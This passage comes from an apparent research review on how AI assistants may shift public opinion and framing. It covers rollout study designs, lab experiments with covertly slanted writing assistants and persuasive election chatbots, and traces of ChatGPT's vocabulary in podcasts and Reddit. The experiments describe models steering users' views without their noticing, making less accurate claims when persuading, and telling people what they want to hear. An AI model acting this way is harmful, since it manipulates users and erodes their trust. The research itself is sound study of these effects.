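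Survey experiments that change the wording completely have found much smaller effects. Djourelova reviewed five that compared "undocumented" with "illegal". Three found that the milder word reduced hostile views or support for restrictive policies by 8% to 11%, and two found no effect. In another comparison, dropping the adjective reduced such views or support by 29%, which would be 16 percentage points on a question with 55% support.

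Years of repetition might explain part of the discrepancy. AP stories also reached people through television and radio, so the newspaper data may understate how much the wording around them changed. Or something else may have changed in counties that relied on AP. Djourelova found no relationship between changes in opinion and changes in local newspapers' use of the term when she included all changes in use, rather than only those caused by the ban. The evidence that opinion shifted slightly is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much any given change in wording contributes.

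The survey asked which policies people supported. It did not ask what they thought the immigration dispute was about, so any change of frame has to be inferred. Several questions still used the term "illegal immigrants", including one about fining businesses that hire them. Readers who no longer saw the term in their newspaper may have reacted to it differently in the survey. This cannot explain the fall in support for border patrols, because the question about them did not contain the term.

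The case closely resembles that of AI assistants because a single source changed its default wording, many others passed the new wording on, and few readers could have known about the decision. Researchers could copy the design if a company changed how its assistant describes an issue. They would need to know beforehand how heavily different places or professions relied on that assistant, and to have a record of its answers before and after the change.

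### Why the usual regression fails when effects grow

When places adopt something at different times, researchers have usually fit one regression to all the data. The regression adjusts for each place's average level and for changes common to all places in each period, and estimates a single effect of exposure. This works badly for effects that build up slowly, as framing drift is supposed to.

Suppose place A adopts an assistant in period 1 and place B in period 2. In each place, the effect is 1 in the first period of use and grows by 1 every period after that. Nothing else changes.

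| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From period 0 to period 1, A rises by 1 and B does not change, so comparing them correctly gives an effect of 1. From period 1 to period 2, B rises by 1 when it adopts the assistant, but A also rises by 1 because the effect on A is still growing. Subtracting A's change from B's gives 0, although the true effect on B is 1.

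Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that the usual regression estimate is a weighted average of all such comparisons, including those that use already exposed places as the comparison group. In this example, the regression gives equal weight to the correct estimate of 1 and the incorrect estimate of 0, so it estimates an effect of 0.5, which is smaller than any effect either place experienced.

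The error would be larger if A's effect had grown by 2 in period 2. The comparison would then give 1 − 2 = −1, and the assistant's estimated effect on B would have the wrong sign. If A's effect had faded from 1 to 0, the comparison would give 1 − (−1) = 2, which is too high. The regression is reliable only if the parallel trends assumption holds and the effect appears at once and then stays the same.

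Comparing places only with others that have not yet been exposed fixes the problem. Callaway and Sant'Anna group places by when they adopted and estimate a separate effect for each group in each period. They take the group's change since the last period before it adopted and subtract the change over the same time in unexposed places. Suppose a third place, C, has no assistant and stays at 0. Comparing A with C correctly gives an effect of 1 in period 1 and 2 in period 2, and comparing B with C correctly gives 1 in period 2.

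Researchers can then average these effects by length of exposure to see whether an effect grows, levels off or fades. Only the earliest adopters have the longest exposures, so if they also respond more strongly, the average effect will seem to grow with time even if it is constant in every place. Following the same places from one period to the next avoids this error.

Callaway and Sant'Anna tried the method on American states that raised their minimum wage between 2001 and 2007. They found that teenage employment fell, whereas a version of the usual regression showed no harm. But they also found evidence that the states had not been moving in parallel before the increases, and they advised readers to interpret the result with care. Their method removes the error caused by effects that grow over time, but it does not correct for a bad comparison group.

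The main Fox News estimate avoids this error because none of the comparison towns had the channel in 2000. The evidence that the effect lasted is less clear. Between 2000 and 2004, Republicans gained another 0.2 points in towns that already had Fox News, relative to the rest, with a standard error of 0.2. DellaVigna and Kaplan concluded that the effect had persisted. But some of the other towns got the channel during those years. If it affected them as it had affected the earlier towns, the gap should have narrowed, unless the effect in the earlier towns was still growing. The 0.2-point gain could therefore reflect a stable effect or a growing one, depending on how many of the other towns got the channel.

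### What a rollout cannot reveal

A comparison between places removes any effect that all of them share. In the two-city example, the share of residents who saw rent control as a supply question rose by six points in the city without the assistant. Suppose two of those points came from national newspapers whose journalists had begun to use assistants. Without assistants anywhere, the share would have risen by four points in both cities. The true effect in the city with the assistant is then four points, but the estimate is still two. If assistants influenced people mainly through national media, laws or school curricula, this method could miss most of the effect.

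Spillover between places has a similar effect, and the AP ban provides direct evidence of it. Firsin (2026), in *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes*, found that attitudes to immigrants also became more favourable in areas with many Facebook connections to the counties that the ban had affected most. The change was larger among people who used social media for political information. Some of Djourelova's comparison counties had therefore probably shifted too, which would make her estimate too low. Firsin's approach also partly solves this problem, because researchers who know how places are connected can measure exposure through those connections and estimate its effect separately.

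*Beyond Parallel Trends* (2025) notes that the comparison group, places not yet exposed, may also shrink as more of them adopt. Estimates for later periods then rest on fewer places, and the last to adopt may be unusual. Once every place has adopted, researchers can no longer estimate the full effect without further assumptions. Randomly assigning access, as one experiment with uncensored internet did, removes the need to assume parallel trends, but that comparison also ends when the control group gets access.

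Researchers can still compare early and late adopters after that point, but they will measure only the effect of the head start. Suppose each year of Mediaset had added 0.2 points to the vote for Berlusconi's party, and that by 1994 half of Italy had watched it for 14 years and the other half for nine. The network would have added 2.8 points in one half and 1.8 in the other, or 2.3 points nationally, but the gap between the halves would have been only one point. If both halves had received it on the same day, there would have been no gap. Companies often launch assistants across a whole country at once, so researchers have had to look for comparisons in the bans and late releases that delayed access in some countries.

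## Laboratory studies of AI persuasion since 2023 and what they leave out

Researchers who control an assistant can randomly give some people a chatbot or writing tool that leans one way, give others a different tool or none, and compare the groups' opinions soon afterwards. More than 100,000 people have taken part in such experiments since 2023, and the results leave little doubt that AI can change people's positions within minutes. It is much less clear how far these results apply to years of ordinary use.

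### Writing assistants that take a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For about half of those with an assistant, hidden instructions made it argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half that it is bad.

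People with an assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue for the side it favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, against 35% of those who wrote alone. The two assistants shifted survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 SD in opposite directions. Both groups had an assistant, so merely having one cannot explain the gap of about 0.4 SD between them.

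Opinions in the posts shifted by about 0.5 SD, more than twice the shift in the survey. Convenience explains some of the difference, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely. What a population writes with assistants may therefore overstate how much its opinions have changed.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, published a larger follow-up in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 2,582 people took part in two experiments. In one, people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. People who only read a list of the assistant's arguments shifted less, so new information cannot fully explain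 the effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of the assistant's users who accepted none of its suggestions.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Warning people about the bias did not measurably reduce the shift, but with some 1,100 people split among several groups, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction.

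Most people in both studies did not notice the slant. Jakesch and colleagues found that even among people whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% considered its suggestions unbalanced. In the later study, three-quarters of users called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Asking users whether their assistant is biased would probably not reveal a slant like this one.

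### Chatbots that argue a case

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of chatbots during national election campaigns in three countries. In the American study, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and then talked to a chatbot that supported one of them. According to a *Nature* press release, participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. The table compares people whose chatbot supported a candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival.

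| Election | Candidate | Gap in the share who would vote for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

The rival chatbots moved people in opposite directions, so each had a smaller effect than these gaps suggest. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 points among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre chatbot gained him 7.2 points normally but only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence.

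The largest study so far is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Its 76,977 British participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statements again. The statements covered 707 positions, balanced between left and right. The most capable models moved agreement by about ten points. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved it by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it about three points more than the message did.

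Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, adding 2.3 points compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Vargiu and Nai (2025) add in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots were especially prone to errors when they supported right-wing positions.

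In 2026, a team with several of the same members compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, offered the best persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and gave championship debaters weeks to prepare. AI still won:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
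| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The advantage therefore seems to come from how much information AI can supply. Everyday assistants also give long, informative answers quickly, although they don't normally select facts to win an argument.

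### Experiments closer to framing

In two further experiments, researchers kept the facts accurate and varied how the AI presented them. Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two little-known events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes the four versions: the Wikipedia entry, GPT-4o's answer to a neutral request, and its answers to requests for a liberal or conservative slant. Afterwards, participants gave their opinions on strikes and on using school curricula to advance social justice.

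On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), people who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and people who read the model's answer to a neutral request averaged 3.57. This comparison is unusually relevant to framing drift because nobody told the model to persuade, and the comparison group read what many people would otherwise have read. But the gap is small for a study of this size. If the four groups were equal in size and participants' scores had a standard deviation of 1, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.18 points or more, so the true effect may well be smaller than 0.10. Karell had half expected to find no effect, and thinks there would probably have been none for well-known events.

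Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, asked 336 Americans whether the government should spend more or less on defence. Three chatbots gave the same budget facts. One was neutral, one framed the issue around values that favour cuts, such as pacifism and domestic needs, and one framed it around values that favour an increase. People who talked to a slanted chatbot moved in the intended direction relative to the neutral group.

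However, some people moved the other way. A third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured an increase. Wise and colleagues call this a backfire effect, but part of it may be ordinary fluctuation. Some people give a more extreme answer the second time they are asked, whatever happens in between. To measure backfire, researchers would have to subtract the share of similar people in the neutral group who also became more extreme.

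Dropout is a bigger problem. Wise and colleagues recruited 514 people and excluded 178 who lost their connection, sent too few messages or didn't finish the survey. If people who disliked a chatbot's framing were more likely to drop out, the chatbot would look more persuasive than it was.

### People choose whether to engage

Laboratory figures come from people paid to read or talk. Outside the laboratory, a political message persuades someone only if they first receive it and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In one of their experiments, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It was about as persuasive as a video of a teacher making the same case, and support was still about 5 percentage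 points higher about five weeks later.

They then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar to anyone who talked to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The average effect on everyone who saw it is then:

0.9% who engage × 5 points of persuasion = about 0.04 points

Chen and colleagues also estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertising. This comparison is sensitive to how much the experimental effects are assumed to shrink in the real world. They asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain, and the median answer was 14%. But Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, and did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. At 14%, video advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

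Laboratory studies expose every participant to the AI's messages, so their results overstate drift in a whole population. The overstatement is smaller for assistants than for a political campaign, because people already use assistants by choice. If a tenth of a city's residents ask an assistant about rents in a year, and each shifts by 0.2 SD, the city's average shifts by 0.02 SD. The share of residents exposed could be much larger if assistants also convey the frame when helping with practical tasks.

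### Effects fade, but exposure repeats

Most of these studies measured opinions right after one conversation or piece of writing. Among people whom Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues interviewed again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of the effect remained after five weeks. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to an online summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. These effects lasted longer than many in the classic framing experiments, but an immediate measurement still overstates the lasting effect of one conversation by a factor of two or three.

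Repetition works in the opposite direction, but as with the framing experiments, how much it adds depends on whether any of the shift is permanent. If a monthly conversation shifts someone's framing by 0.02 SD and 40% of that shift remains a month later, a year of conversations adds up to about 0.10 SD if the remainder is permanent, but only about 0.013 SD if it keeps fading at the same rate. The follow-up interviews ended too early to show whether the remainder lasts or fades.

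There is some evidence that bias can build up within a session. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and each time showed them a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer about a third of the time, and their judgements became more biased. But people probably have less reason to defend a quick judgement about faces than an opinion about rent control. Only experiments that last for weeks, such as a recent eight-week field experiment, can begin to show what happens with opinions.

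### Other sources push back

Participants usually hear only one side and report their opinions before anyone can contradict it. Outside the laboratory, they would also read newspapers, talk to friends and see campaigns, so laboratory studies overestimate persuasion where these other sources favour different frames. Prior knowledge also offers some protection. In the experiment described in *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), biased AI search results strongly affected opinions about ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates, but the effect was weaker among people who had come across the system before.

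Competition between assistants may offer less protection against one-sided framing than competition between political parties does. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had people discuss public policy with models from six companies and found no reliable differences in how the models changed opinions. If the major assistants share a frame, people who consult a second one won't encounter a different frame.

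### The alternative may be a web search

The comparison groups in most persuasion studies do something unrelated, such as chatting about travel. But someone without an assistant might have looked up the same subject elsewhere and changed their mind anyway. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested this alternative in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They had 1,147 people research issues such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine.

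The chatbot and search groups both became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, to nearly the same extent. Their political views also changed similarly. Research increased agreement with progressive statements relative to conservative ones by 0.23 units in the statistical model, and the two groups differed by only 0.02. A study whose comparison group did no research would have attributed all 0.23 units to the chatbot. If search is the right comparison, most laboratory estimates of chatbot persuasion are far too high.

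The result does not rule out drift. The 95% interval for the difference in political views runs from −0.12 to 0.16, so chatbots might have moved those views up to about 70% further than search engines did. The search group may also have read AI-generated summaries. If so, any influence that chatbots and search share would not appear in the difference between the groups, and the comparison would underestimate AI's total effect.

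In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that instructing the chatbot to be persuasive made no detectable difference to the average accuracy of people's beliefs. The chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the large persuasion studies.

### Participants already use assistants

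Experiments estimate the effect of one more conversation on people who may already have had hundreds with AI assistants. Luettgau and colleagues found that even in 2024, 32% of British chatbot users had used one for political information in the run-up to the general election. People who take paid online surveys probably use assistants more than most.

Suppose two years of use have moved regular users 0.10 SD towards the supply frame, and their framing has since levelled off. An experiment that randomly gives half of them another conversation will find almost no effect, because both halves have already shifted. Laboratory figures will then understate the effect of long-term use. Researchers could look for this by comparing new and experienced users, but these users also differ in other ways.

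### Ordinary answers are not campaigns

Most of the large experiments tested assistants that had been instructed to persuade, rather than their default output, so the results are too high as a guide to everyday use. In the history experiment, GPT-4o's default accounts moved readers by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, compared with nearly half a point for the writing assistants that argued for one side. This comparison is rough because the tasks and topics differed. Hewitt and colleagues also describe the effects of their ordinary policy discussions as modest compared with those of models instructed to persuade.

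Companies can change how persuasive a model is without making it larger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave the same persuasive task to two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The later version moved opinions by about 3.5 points more, which they attribute to the final stages of training. If updates change a model's default output as much as its output on persuasive tasks, an experiment's results may apply to a version that people no longer use.

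### People influence one another

Experiments usually don't measure what participants pass on to friends. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, modelled what happens if AI edits people's posts before others read them. They first had nine language models draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics. Although the models were told to preserve the original meaning, they tended to push posts on a given topic in one direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

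In the mathematical model, opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, a person combines their starting opinion with the opinions in other people's posts:

new opinion = *λ* × starting opinion + (1 − *λ*) × average opinion in others' posts

The number *λ* measures stubbornness. The AI moves each post part of the way towards a fixed point:

edited opinion = *m* × original opinion + (1 − *m*) × the AI's neutral point

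Suppose the average starting opinion is 0.40, the AI's neutral point is 0.60 and *m* is 0.9. A single round of editing raises the average opinion in posts by a tenth of the distance, or 0.02. As people read one another's posts, the shift in their actual opinions settles at a multiple of that number. If everyone is equally stubborn, AI edits every post, and each person exerts as much influence as they receive, the multiple is:

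amplification = (1 − *λ*) ÷ (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

The network amplifies the bias 4.7 times when *λ* is 0.1, and average opinion rises by about 0.095. The multiple falls to 1.9 when *λ* is 0.3 and to 0.6 when *λ* is 0.6, so stubborn people dampen the bias.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated about 80,000 users on part of Twitter's real network, with AI editing every post by 60% of them. Across a range of settings, the final shift was at most 8.9 times the initial bias. That figure depends on assumptions that nobody has tested in a population using assistants. For instance, readers in the model always treat an edited post as the writer's real opinion, and no outside news reaches them. On the other hand, the model leaves out the effect that Jakesch and colleagues found on the writers themselves.

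Because of spillover, laboratory figures usually underestimate the effect on a whole population. But conversation can also bring people back to the views of those around them, as Hovland observed, and in that case the figures are too high.

### Positions are not frames

Nearly all of these studies measured what people support, which can change independently of how they frame an issue. Using the results to measure framing would underestimate the change when people adopt a new frame but keep their position, and overestimate it when they change their position but keep their frame. Because the error can go in either direction, no single correction can convert changes in support into changes in framing.

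Adding questions about frames would take little effort. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had some participants explain their initial opinion in their own words, so that the model could tailor its arguments. If they had asked again after the conversation, coders could have checked whether the reasons had changed. Wise and colleagues asked people to explain their views on public spending before and after the chat, and those answers might already contain evidence of new frames.

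### When influence is beneficial

A change in opinion may be an improvement, since an assistant can teach people something true or give them a good argument they hadn't heard. Hewitt and colleagues designed DeliberationBench to distinguish good influence from bad without deciding which opinions are correct. Their standard is the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If talking to an assistant changes opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll does, that is some reason to consider the assistant's influence legitimate.

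One study used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. In it, 4,088 people discussed either the proposals or travel with one of six AI models, which had no instructions to persuade. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The travel group showed no such pattern, so the content of the policy conversations must have produced the pattern.

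But deliberation also brought people closer together, while the AI conversations did not. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the deliberative polls but barely changed after the AI conversations. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, although that rise was not significantly different from the change in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more often than a fellow citizen with different politics would.

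The standard has weaknesses that matter for framing. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. If those experts and the models' training texts share a slant, the two processes will agree because of it. A model might also score badly because it gave people better information than the poll did and so moved their views the other way. Half of the topics concerned how chatbots should behave, and chatbots are not neutral sources on that subject.

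Deliberative polls also start from a fixed list of proposals. If a poll on rents left out allowances for poorer tenants, and an assistant never mentioned them either, the assistant could match the poll perfectly while its users forgot that the option existed. DeliberationBench compares changes in support, so it would need open questions about the dispute and the available options to assess influence on frames.

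## Traces of assistants in speech and writing since 2022

Researchers can compare podcasts, speeches and forum arguments from before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with newer ones, which gives them a baseline even where nobody ran a survey in 2021. Because this method doesn't use a questionnaire, it doesn't depend on people remembering how often they use an assistant, and researchers' questions can't change how people talk.

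People who publish text are not a random sample of the population, and an assistant may have written some of what they publish. The most informative studies therefore look at unscripted speech.

### Scoring words by how much ChatGPT prefers them

To look for ChatGPT's influence, researchers have to know which words it would spread. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a study they have since extended to podcasts from 2026, had three early GPT models polish, improve or clarify scientific abstracts written by people. They then compared the share of abstracts containing each word before and after editing. If *p* is that share, the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and:

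GPT score = ln(odds in edited texts) − ln(odds in original texts)

A word that appears in 0.1% of the original abstracts and 6% of the edited ones has a score of about 4.2. "Delve" scored above 4, more than any other word. A score near zero means the models added the word about as often as they removed it.

### Finding unscripted speech

Yakura and colleagues collected 1,407,131 English-language podcast episodes published between 2017 and April 2026. They kept only those with at least two speakers who took turns. To exclude scripted interviews, they also trained a classifier on recordings that people had rated for hesitations, repetitions and filler words. The classifier was about 90% accurate. The two filters left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk.

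They transcribed every episode with the same software, because a platform can change how it produces its own transcripts. In YouTube's transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because the company had switched to software that writes it down. Anyone relying on those transcripts would have mistaken this for a change in how people spoke.

### A synthetic control for each word

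A word can become more common for many reasons, so a rise after 2022 doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT caused it. All English speakers got ChatGPT at about the same time, so researchers can't compare places that had it with places that didn't. Yakura and colleagues instead compared each word with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words unaffected by ChatGPT whose combined frequency matched that word's frequency before ChatGPT's release.

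Suppose a word appeared in 10 of every 1,000 episodes in 2017 and 12 in 2022. Over the same years, word A rose from 10 to 16 and word B stayed at 10. A weighted average of one-third A and two-thirds B also rises from 10 to 12, so it can serve as the control. If A reaches 19 by 2024 and B is still at 10, the control is 13. If the first word appears in 18 episodes per 1,000 that year, it is 38% above its control.

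The words in the mix must be ones that ChatGPT has not affected, so Yakura and colleagues used only words with scores near zero. They also excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the word being studied, since people who start saying "delve" may stop saying "explore", and a fall in "explore" would exaggerate the gap. From the rest, they took the 100 whose use had most closely tracked that of the studied word over six years, and software chose the weights.

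Words whose frequencies rose and fell together for six years may still diverge by coincidence, for example because podcasts take up new topics. To see how often this happens, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words as if ChatGPT had favoured it. "Delve" diverged from its control more than any of the 100 did, relative to how closely each word had matched its control beforehand. That gives a p-value of 1 in 101, the lowest this test can produce.

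Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that ChatGPT also changed how people use the comparison words. If it did, the gap still shows that the favoured words gained on the comparison words, but it doesn't measure how far speech as a whole has moved.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

| Podcast category | "Delve" relative to its control, 13 to 18 months after release | The same, in the last six months of data |
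|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise in science and technology has a 95% interval of 22% to 63%. The estimate for the sample from all categories is much smaller, and in sports podcasts the word was slightly below its control. So the rise is evidence about people who talk about technology and business for an audience, rather than about English speakers in general.

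The decline began around mid-2024. By then journalists and social media users were mocking "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and speakers may have started to avoid it. OpenAI's newer models also used the word less. When GPT-3.5 edited abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. GPT-4o, which became free to use in May 2024, multiplied them by 40, and GPT-5 used the word less than human authors do. The podcasts cannot show how much each change contributed.

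A researcher who compared only 2022 with 2026 would have concluded that ChatGPT had no influence on "delve", or had made it rarer. Detecting an effect that reverses requires frequent measurements and a record of what assistants were saying at each point. Changes in framing might reverse less readily, because a frame is harder to notice and mock than an odd verb, but nobody has tested this.

Other words kept their gains, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase". Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common relative to their controls and eight became less common. If each word were equally likely to go either way, independently of the rest, 28 or more would rise about once in 1,700 tries. Such words probably move together to some extent, so the true odds are less extreme. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not decline.

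The timing also fits ChatGPT's release. When Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the real one, the 36 words showed almost no acceleration on average. The size of the effect is less clear. Half of the words peaked about 50% or more above their controls, but this measures each word only at its highest point. The average acceleration, which they report per year, implies a gain of only about 11% after 18 months.

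### An experiment with synonyms

Podcasters might have picked up these words from articles and colleagues without using a chatbot. To test whether a chatbot alone can change someone's vocabulary, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each player. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

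*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that users in real ChatGPT conversations adapted their style to the model about as much as people adapt to a human partner. The picture-description experiment therefore makes the podcast result more believable, but it lasted only minutes. The players also thought they were describing the pictures for a future player of the same game, which may have encouraged them to keep using the game's vocabulary.

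### A smaller study with a similar estimate

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, reached a more cautious conclusion from unscripted English. They looked for 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI and found 20 of them in the podcasts they studied. Fourteen of these had become more common, five significantly so, but the increase in "delve" was not significant. Six had become less common, with "realm" and "crucial" falling significantly. On average the 20 words rose by about 23%, while their synonyms rose by 3%. Anderson and colleagues called this a moderate and selective convergence.

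| | Yakura and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 824,634 episodes | 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts |
| Measure | Share of episodes containing a word | Uses per million words |
| Comparison | Synthetic control | Same podcasts in earlier years, and synonyms |
| Change in "delve" | +44% in science and technology | +47% |

The two estimates for "delve" are nearly identical, but the one based on 22 million words is less precise because a sample of that size contains very few uses of such a rare word. The figures imply about 30 uses before 2022 and 50 afterwards. With so few, a study will usually detect a change only if the word becomes almost twice as common. The later period ran from 2023 to 2025, so it mixed the rise of "delve" with part of its fall.

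The mix of podcasts could also distort the results. Each show contributed equal numbers of episodes to both periods, but episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast grew longer, and its share of all the words rose from 21% to 31%. If he and his guests use "surpass" more often than other speakers, that alone would make the word look more popular. Anderson and colleagues also suspect that "align" rose partly because people were talking more about aligning AI with human values.

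They also stress that they had no counterfactual. Some of the words were already spreading before 2022, and language models may have learned to favour them for that reason. The larger study's synthetic control addresses this problem because it has to reproduce the earlier trend. That makes the larger study better evidence that ChatGPT caused the change. The smaller one is useful mainly as an independent check that similar words became more common in speech.

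### Why written text is weaker evidence

A writer who uses "delve" in a report may have adopted the word or may have pasted a paragraph from ChatGPT, and only the first is a change in the writer's habits. Written text has changed a good deal since 2022. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words associated with AI became more common in news writing while matched words did not. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) found a steady increase in undisclosed AI text in British and Swedish parliamentary documents. They point out that politicians may also read AI-written speeches aloud, so a debate transcript may not show how the speakers normally talk.

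An assistant can change the argument as well as the wording. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with AI contained half as many pronouns, as impersonal statements replaced arguments from the writer's own experience. A tenant who would have written "my children will have to change schools" may send the council a letter about community stability. A researcher coding such letters would find a new frame even if the tenant had not adopted it.

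*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI-assisted text misrepresents the people who use it. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version from each writer's rating, notes or finished paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

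Readers who did not know which version they were reading rated the writers of the AI text as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. They also saw these writers as more alike, with the standard deviation of perceived confidence falling from 24.1 to 20.5. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not help. If a population began to write this way, its texts would suggest that people were becoming more confident and more alike even if no one's views had changed.

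About half of those who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph. Some of the difference may therefore come from the AI correcting clumsy writing. But most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, and the texts cannot show which of them had actually become more extreme.

The timing of a change in writing can also mislead. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) tracked em-dashes, which many people associate with AI, in US congressional press releases. The share of releases containing one rose only from 12.9% in 2022 to 14.7% in 2024, then jumped to 24.8% in 2025. A comparison of the months around ChatGPT's release would have missed that jump.

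### Before and after ChatGPT on Reddit

For *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) collected 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They scored each comment's slant from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), based on whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in the 2021 Congressional Record. They then took the change in slant from autumn 2022 to the following winter and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier.

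Comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 points further left, and those by conservative-leaning authors 0.003 points further right. Most comments score close to zero, so this shift is enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Hostility and toxicity fell slightly. Comments that a detector classed as AI-assisted tended to echo the slant of whatever they replied to. Wang and colleagues attribute the polarisation to this echoing.

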